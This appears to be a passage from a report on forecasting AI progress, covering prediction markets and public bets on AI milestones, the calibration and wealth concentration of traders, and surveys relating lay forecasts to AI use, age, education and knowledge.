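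More money doesn't reliably make prediction markets more accurate either. *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) tested this using bettors' winnings, which they tend to spend on the kinds of contracts they already trade. Winnings are largely luck, so they add money to some markets for reasons unrelated to how hard those events are to predict. Decker found that this extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy in the short run, but he adds that the prospect of a large market could still persuade people to build better forecasting methods. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) found a link between trading volume and accuracy, but only for contracts that ran for at least 90 days.

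### What people trade on AI

The AI contracts that recur most regularly are bets on which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of a week, month or year. Others are bets on whether a company will release a named model by some date, or whether any model will reach a stated score on a benchmark. Contracts on artificial general intelligence often depend on whether a company announces that it has built it. The price of these contracts is a forecast of the announcement, which a company might make early for publicity or withhold for legal reasons.

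AI makes up a tiny share of trading on prediction markets. About 90% of Kalshi's volume is sports betting. Asterisk counted dozens of AI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, with about $25 million traded in total. A single Kalshi contract on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl drew $47.3 million, according to Steptoe's *It's Not on the House*. That contract also shows how much can depend on a definition. The rapper Cardi B danced on stage and mouthed the words without a microphone, and traders disagreed about whether she had performed.

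The contracts on the best model depend on definitions too. They use the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Asterisk objects that votes aren't an objective test of ability and that a week is too short to inform any decision. The author runs a company that sells AI forecasts, which compete with markets, but the objection is still valid.

In the first week of January 2025, Polymarket's traders gave Google a 36% chance of leading the Arena ranking at the end of the year, OpenAI 33%, xAI 12% and Anthropic 10%. The 2025 Manifold question *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* records these prices, and its own traders later put Google at 44% and OpenAI at 26%. Google finished first. The log penalty, where lower is better, is 1.02 for the January price and 0.82 for the later one, compared with 1.39 for giving the four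 companies equal chances. The traders' forecast a year ahead was therefore only modestly better than equal chances.

The outcome of a Polymarket contract for the end of August 2025 depended on a detail in its rules. OpenAI was the clear favourite, at around 75%, before it launched GPT-5 on 7 August. GPT-5 then went to the top of the leaderboard's default ranking, but OpenAI's price fell below 20% within hours. The default ranking uses "style control", a statistical adjustment for voters' preference for long and neatly formatted answers. Polymarket's rules called for the ranking without that adjustment, where Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was still ahead, and the contract paid out on Google. The fall in OpenAI's price was therefore not a reliable guide to the quality of GPT-5.

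Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?* quotes the October 2025 rules, which again switched style control off. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* shows that Polymarket also offered a version with style control on for December, so two contracts on the "best" model could pay out on different companies. Both break ties alphabetically, which favours Google over xAI. The Manifold question splits a tie between the companies instead, so its prices aren't strictly comparable with Polymarket's.

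Metaculus had a clearer miss in 2026. In July its users gave a 15% chance that an AI system would win the site's summer cup, Alexander reports. By 20 August a bot was leading by 40 points (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*), and AI systems went on to take the top two places. The 15% forecast has a Brier score of 0.72. Few people were better placed to judge, since the forecasters were competing against the bots.

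### A million forecasts

One contract can't show whether 15% was a reasonable price, because unlikely things sometimes happen. A 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, by Justin Dickerson, Michael Gilead and three colleagues, instead pooled 1,014,122 forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus to measure calibration. The forecasts span ten years and twelve subject areas, and were made from hours to years before the outcome. According to the abstract, which Tabarrok (2026) reprints in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time overall.

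NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that prediction market forecasts were well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life. They became more accurate later, mainly because traders got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. But the forecast probabilities were too high for events in technology, military conflict and international relations, and too low for those in elections.

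The result for technology seems to contradict the record on AI, where forecasters have mostly underestimated progress, but technology is a much broader category. Many technology contracts are probably bets on whether a product will arrive by a deadline, and products are often late. The cost of waiting also keeps the prices of unlikely events too high. So the study doesn't justify lowering every AI price, and it gives no separate figure for AI that could show whether those prices are too high or too low.

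Decker objects that even useless forecasts can be well calibrated. For a stricter test, he uses the fact that the Brier score splits into three parts:

(1/N) Σ n_k (f_k − o_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k (o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The first part is the calibration error. The second, where ō is the share of all events that happened, grows as forecasters better separate likely events from unlikely ones. The third depends only on the events themselves. A forecaster who picks the winner of every match with certainty and is wrong once in a hundred has a small calibration error but scores 0.01, far better than a perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 50%. Decker finds that markets also do well on this stricter measure, beating most other available forecasts except bookmakers' odds on sport.

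The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, suggested that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The researchers were more careful in the published abstract, where they wrote instead that the platforms offer no certainty about individual events.

### Bets between two people

A public bet is a market with two traders, and the odds put limits on what each believes. Someone who stakes a to win b should accept only if she puts her chance of winning above

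a / (a + b).

| For AI | Against AI | Date | Stakes | AI's side wins if | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Paul Christiano | November 2021 | None; published probabilities | An AI reaches gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Reached in July 2025 |
| Scott Alexander | Vitor, a reader of his blog | June 2022 | $100 each | An AI draws at least three of five complicated scenes correctly by June 2025 | Alexander announced a win in July 2025 |
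| Matthew Barnett | Bryan Caplan | January 2023 | $500 each | An AI gets A grades on five of six of Caplan's economics exams by January 2029 | GPT-4 earned a first A in March 2023 |
| Miles Brundage | Gary Marcus | December 2024 | Brundage $20,000, Marcus $2,000, both to charity | AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Open |

Caplan, an economist, offered his bet after ChatGPT earned a D on one of his exams. About two months later, GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, one of the best results in the class. The bet required success on five exams, so this result didn't settle it, but Caplan had allowed six years for the whole improvement.

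Alexander's bet took three years to settle. One scene was a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder that holds a key in its mouth. In September 2022 he declared victory with pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen did not generate images of people, so he had asked for robots instead. He withdrew the claim after readers objected that he hadn't bet on robots and that some details were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-4o eventually generated the scenes as described.

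Yudkowsky and Christiano, both AI safety researchers, forecast whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2022 and 2025, but they never staked money on it. Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more and Christiano at 8% or less, so the gold in 2025 favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a factor of at least two. If AI had failed, the result would have favoured Christiano's by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92/0.84). Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years, and the systems that reached gold in 2025 did fail on the hardest problem, which was the last.

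The fourth bet has the most lopsided odds. Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, can expect to break even only if he thinks AI is at least 91% likely to do eight of the tasks. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, needs to think there is only a 9% chance that it won't, so he could take the bet while believing that AI will probably succeed. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-quality book and making a Nobel-quality discovery, which a panel of judges will have to assess. Because the money goes to charity, the odds may also reflect generosity more than belief.

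In the first three bets, events have favoured the person who expected more from AI. But these bets are famous, and people remember surprising wins better than dull ones. All four bets are also between people who follow AI closely, so they don't show what most adults expected.

### Whose beliefs set the price

A poll counts every respondent about equally, whereas a market counts dollars. If traders bet so as to make their money grow fastest in the long run, the price equals their average belief weighted by wealth:

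c = Σ w_i p_i / Σ w_i,

where w_i is the money trader i has and p_i is the probability she gives. Imagine a thousand occasional traders with $20 each who think an AI milestone 40% likely, and ten professionals with $10,000 each who think it 10% likely. The price is 15%, although 99% of the traders believe 40%.

Real markets are nearly this unequal. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) sorts Kalshi's election traders by how often they traded.

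| Number of trades | Gain or loss per $100 traded | Men | Under 30 | Share of money traded | Share of traders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $56 loss | 79% | 48% | 0.1% | 13% |
| 2–10 | $10 loss | 85% | 53% | 2% | 57% |
| 11–100 | $10 loss | 89% | 51% | 5% | 24% |
| 101–5,000 | $1.60 loss | 92% | 44% | 15% | 5% |
| More than 5,000 | $1.50 gain | 96% | 33% | 79% | 0.2% |

People who made ten trades or fewer were 70% of traders but accounted for only 2% of the money. Even they don't resemble the adult population, since more than four in five were men and about half were under 30. The heaviest traders were the only group to profit, which helps explain how prices can be accurate when most traders are wrong.

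Similarly, the top 1% of Polymarket wallets account for 79.2% of the money, according to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026). Only three of the 100 biggest wallets were also among the 100 that traded on the most events, so the people who move election prices may never look at a contract on AI. According to the Jerusalem Post, a working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram and co-authors finds that about 3% of Polymarket's traders account for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer.

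Market prices are therefore poor evidence of what laypeople believe. The traders in the table's first row come closest to ordinary adults who bet a few dollars on a hunch. An exchange could publish how these traders split on AI contracts, but that would show only which side they took at the going price, much like a yes-or-no poll.

### AI systems as traders

Some of the traders are AI systems. FutureSearch, whose head wrote the Asterisk article, put AI forecasters into a play-money market in January 2024, and he says they beat most human traders even with the models available then. In 2026 the founder of another company told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. He didn't expect to repeat it, because his system had already taken most of the easy profits and similar systems had started to compete with it.

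AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on general questions, but combining more of them doesn't by itself improve accuracy. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots nearly tied with professional forecasters, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points per question. A market with many AI traders could still produce accurate prices if the more accurate traders end up with most of the money.

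AI traders may not improve prices much on questions about AI itself. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI published its solution to one of the problems in September. If AI traders make the same mistake as people, their trades will push the price towards that mistake, and a trader who sees that people and AIs agree may take this for independent confirmation.

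### Are prices the best signal available?

The strongest evidence for markets comes from subjects where traders get frequent feedback. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) found that after an hour of trading, Kalshi's prices had about 10% less error than the best single public forecast and were more accurate in six of seven cities. Prices also seem to contain information that superforecasters miss. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that superforecasters were more accurate than Polymarket, but that a weighted average of the two, with 60% on superforecasters and 40% on Polymarket, was more accurate than either. Unlike a survey, a market also lets anyone who thinks the crowd underrates AI profit from correcting it.

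A bet on tomorrow's temperature settles within a day, so traders quickly learn from their errors and can soon use their money again. With a bet on an AI milestone four years away, they may wait years for both. Prices in small markets can also be badly wrong. Kalshi's early contracts on Covid averaged about $8,000 in trading, and one on German case numbers stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant arrived and pushed cases high enough for it to pay out. In AI markets, some of the best-informed traders could be lab staff who know release dates and test results in advance. Their trades would make prices more accurate, but outsiders couldn't tell whether a price reflected inside knowledge or a rumour, and other traders might leave after losing money to the insiders.

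The usefulness of a price also depends on the contract. For a release date next month, a busy market probably reflects news faster than any panel could. Prices are less useful for AI's share of work hours in 2030 or the arrival of human-level AI, because traders must tie up their money for a long time, little money is bet, and the terms are loosely defined. If Kalshi or Polymarket listed contracts with the same wording and deadlines as LEAP's questions, scorers could compare prices directly with the forecasts of the public, the experts and the superforecasters.

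## Explaining lay forecasts by AI use and technical knowledge

Market prices mostly reflect the beliefs of a few heavy traders, so they can't explain why ordinary adults forecast as they do. In LEAP, members of the public disagreed a great deal. Murphy and colleagues attribute 63% of the variation in the public's forecasts to differences between people and 37% to each person's own uncertainty. Among experts, the split was about even.

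Experience with AI may explain these differences. People who use AI every day, or know how it works, might expect faster progress, as experts mostly do. But if heavy users expect too much, their forecasts could be less accurate than other laypeople's, even if they are closer to the experts'.

### What heavy users expect

The best recent figures on AI use come from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026). The center surveyed 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, nearly all of whom had taken the first survey. It counts people who used AI many times or almost every day in the past month as heavy users, those who used it less often as light users, and those who didn't use it as non-users.

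| Expected effect of AI over the next ten years | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good for medical research (spring) | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| Good for education and skills (summer) | 14% | 23% | 44% |
| Good for the economy (spring) | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| Good for the country overall (summer) | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Bad for the country overall (summer) | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Bad for jobs (summer) | 58% | 59% | 57% |
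| Bad for household utility costs (spring) | 34% | 39% | 38% |
| Bad for privacy (summer) | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Like Pew's questions, these mix prediction with judgement, so the rows on the country as a whole are weak evidence of what people think will happen. The rows on medical research and jobs are more useful, because a good effect on medical research must mean more or better discoveries, and a bad effect on jobs presumably means fewer or worse jobs. Heavy users were more than twice as likely as non-users to expect a good effect on medical research, but no more likely to expect a bad effect on jobs.

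Uncertainty among non-users explains little of the gap between them and heavy users. On medical research, 23% of non-users and 5% of heavy users had no opinion, but leaving those people out only narrows the gap from 41 points to about 36. On jobs, the groups differed in how negative an effect they expected, with 41% of non-users and 26% of heavy users expecting a very negative one.

Party affiliation predicted people's expectations for jobs better than AI use did. Among Democrats, 66% expected AI to have a bad effect on jobs, compared with 50% among Republicans, although about a third of each group were heavy AI users.

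### Age, sex and education

Younger adults use AI more and hear more about it than older adults, but they are more pessimistic about its effects. Kennedy and colleagues found in June 2025 that 62% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 32% of those 65 and over. About six in ten of the younger group thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively and at forming relationships, compared with about four in ten of the older group.

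The Annenberg figures on medical research show how poorly use explains the difference between age groups. In spring 2026, 43% of adults under 30 were heavy users, compared with 31% of those 65 and over. If use alone determined people's answers, applying the rates in the table to each age group's mix of users would give

0.43 × 72 + 0.45 × 52 + 0.12 × 31 ≈ 58%

of the younger group expecting a good effect, and about 52% of the older group. The actual figures were 43% and 63%. Heavy users may still be more hopeful than non-users of the same age, but the center doesn't publish answers by age and use together.

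Sex is also a poor stand-in for knowledge. Kennedy and colleagues found that 53% of men and 41% of women had heard a lot about AI, and American men are also somewhat more hopeful about its effect on the country. But the gap in optimism is wider among experts, who all work on AI. McClain and colleagues report that 81% of male experts and 64% of female experts expected AI to benefit them personally.

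More educated people report using AI much more often. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 46% said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 20% of those with no more than a high-school diploma. Sweden provides the best evidence on whether people's predictions also differ by education and knowledge.

### Self-rated knowledge in Sweden

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of 1,026 Swedish adults from a random sample, conducted between June and October 2024. About a quarter of the people invited took part. Respondents rated their own knowledge of AI and said whether AI would bring about each of six developments, such as mass unemployment or major medical breakthroughs. For each development they expected, they then estimated how long it would take, from less than a year to more than 20 years.

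The researchers sorted respondents into three groups by their yes-or-no answers. Optimists (47%) expected medical breakthroughs and few harms. Ambivalent people (42%) mostly expected medical breakthroughs too, but also mass unemployment, damage to democracy and machines beyond human control. Sceptics (11%) expected few benefits or harms.

People who rated their knowledge as good had 2.78 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, after allowing for age, sex and education. If people with little knowledge had four optimists for every sceptic, otherwise similar people with good knowledge would have about eleven. The odds of being an optimist rather than ambivalent were only 1.25 times as high, which could be chance. Dividing the two ratios gives the odds of being ambivalent rather than a sceptic:

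2.78 / 1.25 ≈ 2.2.

People who said they knew more about AI were more likely to expect it to change a lot, but not clearly more likely to expect the change to be good. Higher education had a similar effect, with ratios of 2.56 and 1.69, though it also favoured optimism over ambivalence. Swedish men rated their knowledge higher than women did, but were more likely to be ambivalent than optimistic.

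Knowledge had almost nothing to do with when people expected these developments. Its correlation with the expected date was close to zero for five of the six, including machines that can do every job as well as people. For uncontrollable superintelligence it was 0.14, with more knowledgeable people giving later dates. Age may explain part of that, because older respondents rated their knowledge lower and gave earlier dates. Holding age constant reduces the correlation to

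(0.144 − 0.314 × 0.190) / √((1 − 0.314²)(1 − 0.190²)) ≈ 0.09,

which is too small to tell from zero among the 320 or so people who gave a date. These correlations also leave out everyone who answered "will not", which was 72% of respondents on the question about jobs.

Self-rated knowledge may also measure interest or confidence more than understanding. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a study of physicians that found no relationship between self-rated knowledge of AI and attitudes towards its use in medicine. A short test of what current systems can and can't do would be a better measure.

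### Careful forecasters in LEAP's public sample

Among LEAP's public participants, those who were more accurate on earlier questions didn't consistently forecast faster or slower AI progress than those who were less accurate, so carelessness is unlikely to explain why the public forecasts less progress than experts do. Murphy and colleagues report correlations of −0.2 to 0.27 between past accuracy and forecasts, so past accuracy explained at most about 7% of the variation in how people's forecasts ranked on any question.

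People with poor forecasting records expected more from AI in drug discovery and mathematics, more electricity use by AI and more driverless rides, while those with good records expected more investment in AI and more use of it for companionship.

Carelessness might even raise some forecasts. Driverless cars make only 0.27% of trips, so someone who picks a percentage at random will almost certainly pick one that is too high. But this can't fully explain the pattern, because daily companionship also started low, at 6%.

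Ignorance of AI could still explain the lay forecasts. People who forecast share prices and temperatures well are careful and have a feel for probabilities, but they can still share an outdated picture of what AI can do. Luck also makes the correlations look weaker than they are. If luck accounted for half the variation in the accuracy scores, a true correlation of 0.38 would appear as 0.27.

### Does technical depth matter among experts?

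If technical knowledge drove forecasts, computer scientists should differ from economists and policy specialists. But only 32 of LEAP's 408 comparisons between expert professions showed a significant difference. The groups are small, so it helps to work out what size of gap the comparisons could have detected. For two groups of n and m people who don't really differ, the standard error of Cliff's δ is

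√((n + m + 1) / (3nm)).

With 70 people in each group, the standard error of the gap between two groups is about 0.10, so a gap must reach roughly 0.19 to count as significant. The average gap between experts and the public was 0.16. A real gap of that size between two professions would usually fall short of significance, but if every pair of professions differed that much, about a third of the comparisons should have been significant, and only 8% were. The professions are therefore probably closer to one another than experts are to the public.

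This suggests that being able to build an AI system adds little to a forecast once someone follows the field closely. It doesn't show that knowledge is irrelevant for people who don't follow the field, because even LEAP's non-technical experts know far more about AI than most adults. Many of its economists study AI, and its policy specialists work at places such as RAND and Epoch AI.

Karger and colleagues similarly found, in their study of AI's economic effects, that differences between groups were small compared with disagreement within them. Experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive. Knowing how a language model works is little help in predicting those economic effects.

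### What people do with new information

In March 2024, Anil Menon and a co-author named Zhang ran a randomised experiment on whether people revise their views when told when experts expect AI to threaten jobs. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, three groups read a date of 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth read no date. People who read an early date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read a late one. ScienceBlog reports that participants did come to expect automation slightly sooner. Oddly, the 2060 date caused more worry about losing jobs within ten years than the 2026 date did, perhaps because people found the later date more believable.

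The experiment gave people an expert's prediction, so it didn't test what they would learn from using a good model. Concrete results may be more persuasive than a prediction. Judging by the errors that Epoch AI reports, the median FrontierMath forecast in AI Digest's survey was about 28% before OpenAI announced o3 and about 45% afterward. Respondents weren't assigned to answer before or after the announcement, so some of the rise may reflect who answered when. Most had also worked with AI or studied it, so the public might not react as strongly.

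The public's views of AI have changed little across repeated surveys. Members of the public in LEAP barely changed their view of AI's importance over nine months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Among the 1,241 people who answered both Annenberg surveys, the share expecting AI to be bad for the country fell by 1.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that answers the question directly. Researchers could give a random half of a public sample a month's access to one of the best current models, collect forecasts from everyone before and after, and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known.

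### Which explanation fits best

Heavy users are more hopeful about AI, but they don't expect it to do more harm to jobs. This may be because using AI teaches them both what it can do and where it fails. Someone who regularly corrects a chatbot's mistakes, for example, can be impressed by it and still feel safe at work. If heavy users had learned only that AI is more capable than they thought, they should also expect more harm to jobs.

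Hopeful people may also be more likely to start using AI, and the survey figures fit this just as well. In spring 2026, heavy users made up 38% of the Annenberg sample. The share of heavy users was

0.38 × 0.72 / 0.57 ≈ 48%

among people who expected AI to be good for medical research, and about 25% among everyone else. If being hopeful doubled a person's chance of becoming a heavy user, the figures would look exactly as they do, even if using AI had never changed anyone's mind.

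The changes between the two Annenberg surveys offer weak support for this. The share of heavy users fell from 38% to 34%, while heavy users became more hopeful about the country and non-users became less hopeful. The sample's overall view hardly changed. This pattern would appear if disappointed users cut back, but the changes within each group are small enough to be chance. The center could check by comparing people whose use rose with people whose use fell, though the comparison would be rough. Reported use in the two surveys had a correlation of only 0.66, and some of the apparent changes must be inconsistent answers.

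Old or free tools might also mislead people about what AI can do. Someone who gave up on a chatbot in 2023 because it invented facts may still judge AI by that experience, and would count as a non-user in the Annenberg data. These surveys don't report which models people use, so their data can't be used to test this idea. If it is right, people who pay for the newest models should expect more from AI than equally heavy users of free ones.

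How much people hear about AI doesn't explain much by itself. In summer 2026, 91% of heavy users had heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 53% of non-users, and the heavy users were more hopeful. But adults under 30 were less hopeful than those 65 and over, even though more of them had heard that much (89% compared with 69%). What people hear and who they hear it from may matter more. That would also fit the difference between the parties on jobs.

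For now, it is safer to assume that much of the difference between AI users' and non-users' forecasts existed before the users tried AI. The surveys can't show how much using AI adds to that difference.

### Whether informed people predict better

There is much less evidence on accuracy. The Annenberg and Pew questions have no clear outcomes to score, and Murphy and colleagues don't report the public's forecasts by AI use. The experts' record is only weak evidence on whether technical knowledge helps, because experts came closer than the public on FrontierMath but appear further off on driverless taxis.

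Detailed knowledge can also lead forecasters to a convincing argument for the wrong number. Many of AI Digest's respondents expected AI companies to hold back high scores on Cybench, the computer security benchmark, because such scores would invite scrutiny. Their median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI developed FrontierMath, and its reviewer had expected a score clearly above 50% by the end of 2025. He had reasoned from the problems' difficulty levels, but these didn't closely match which problems AI solved. The survey's median forecast of 40% was almost exactly right.

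LEAP could test this on the public by asking its 1,400 members how they use AI and comparing their errors. The test should include questions where high forecasts did best, such as FrontierMath, and questions where they now look wrong, such as driverless taxi rides in 2027. If heavy users were more accurate on both kinds of question, that would be evidence that they know more and are not just more optimistic.
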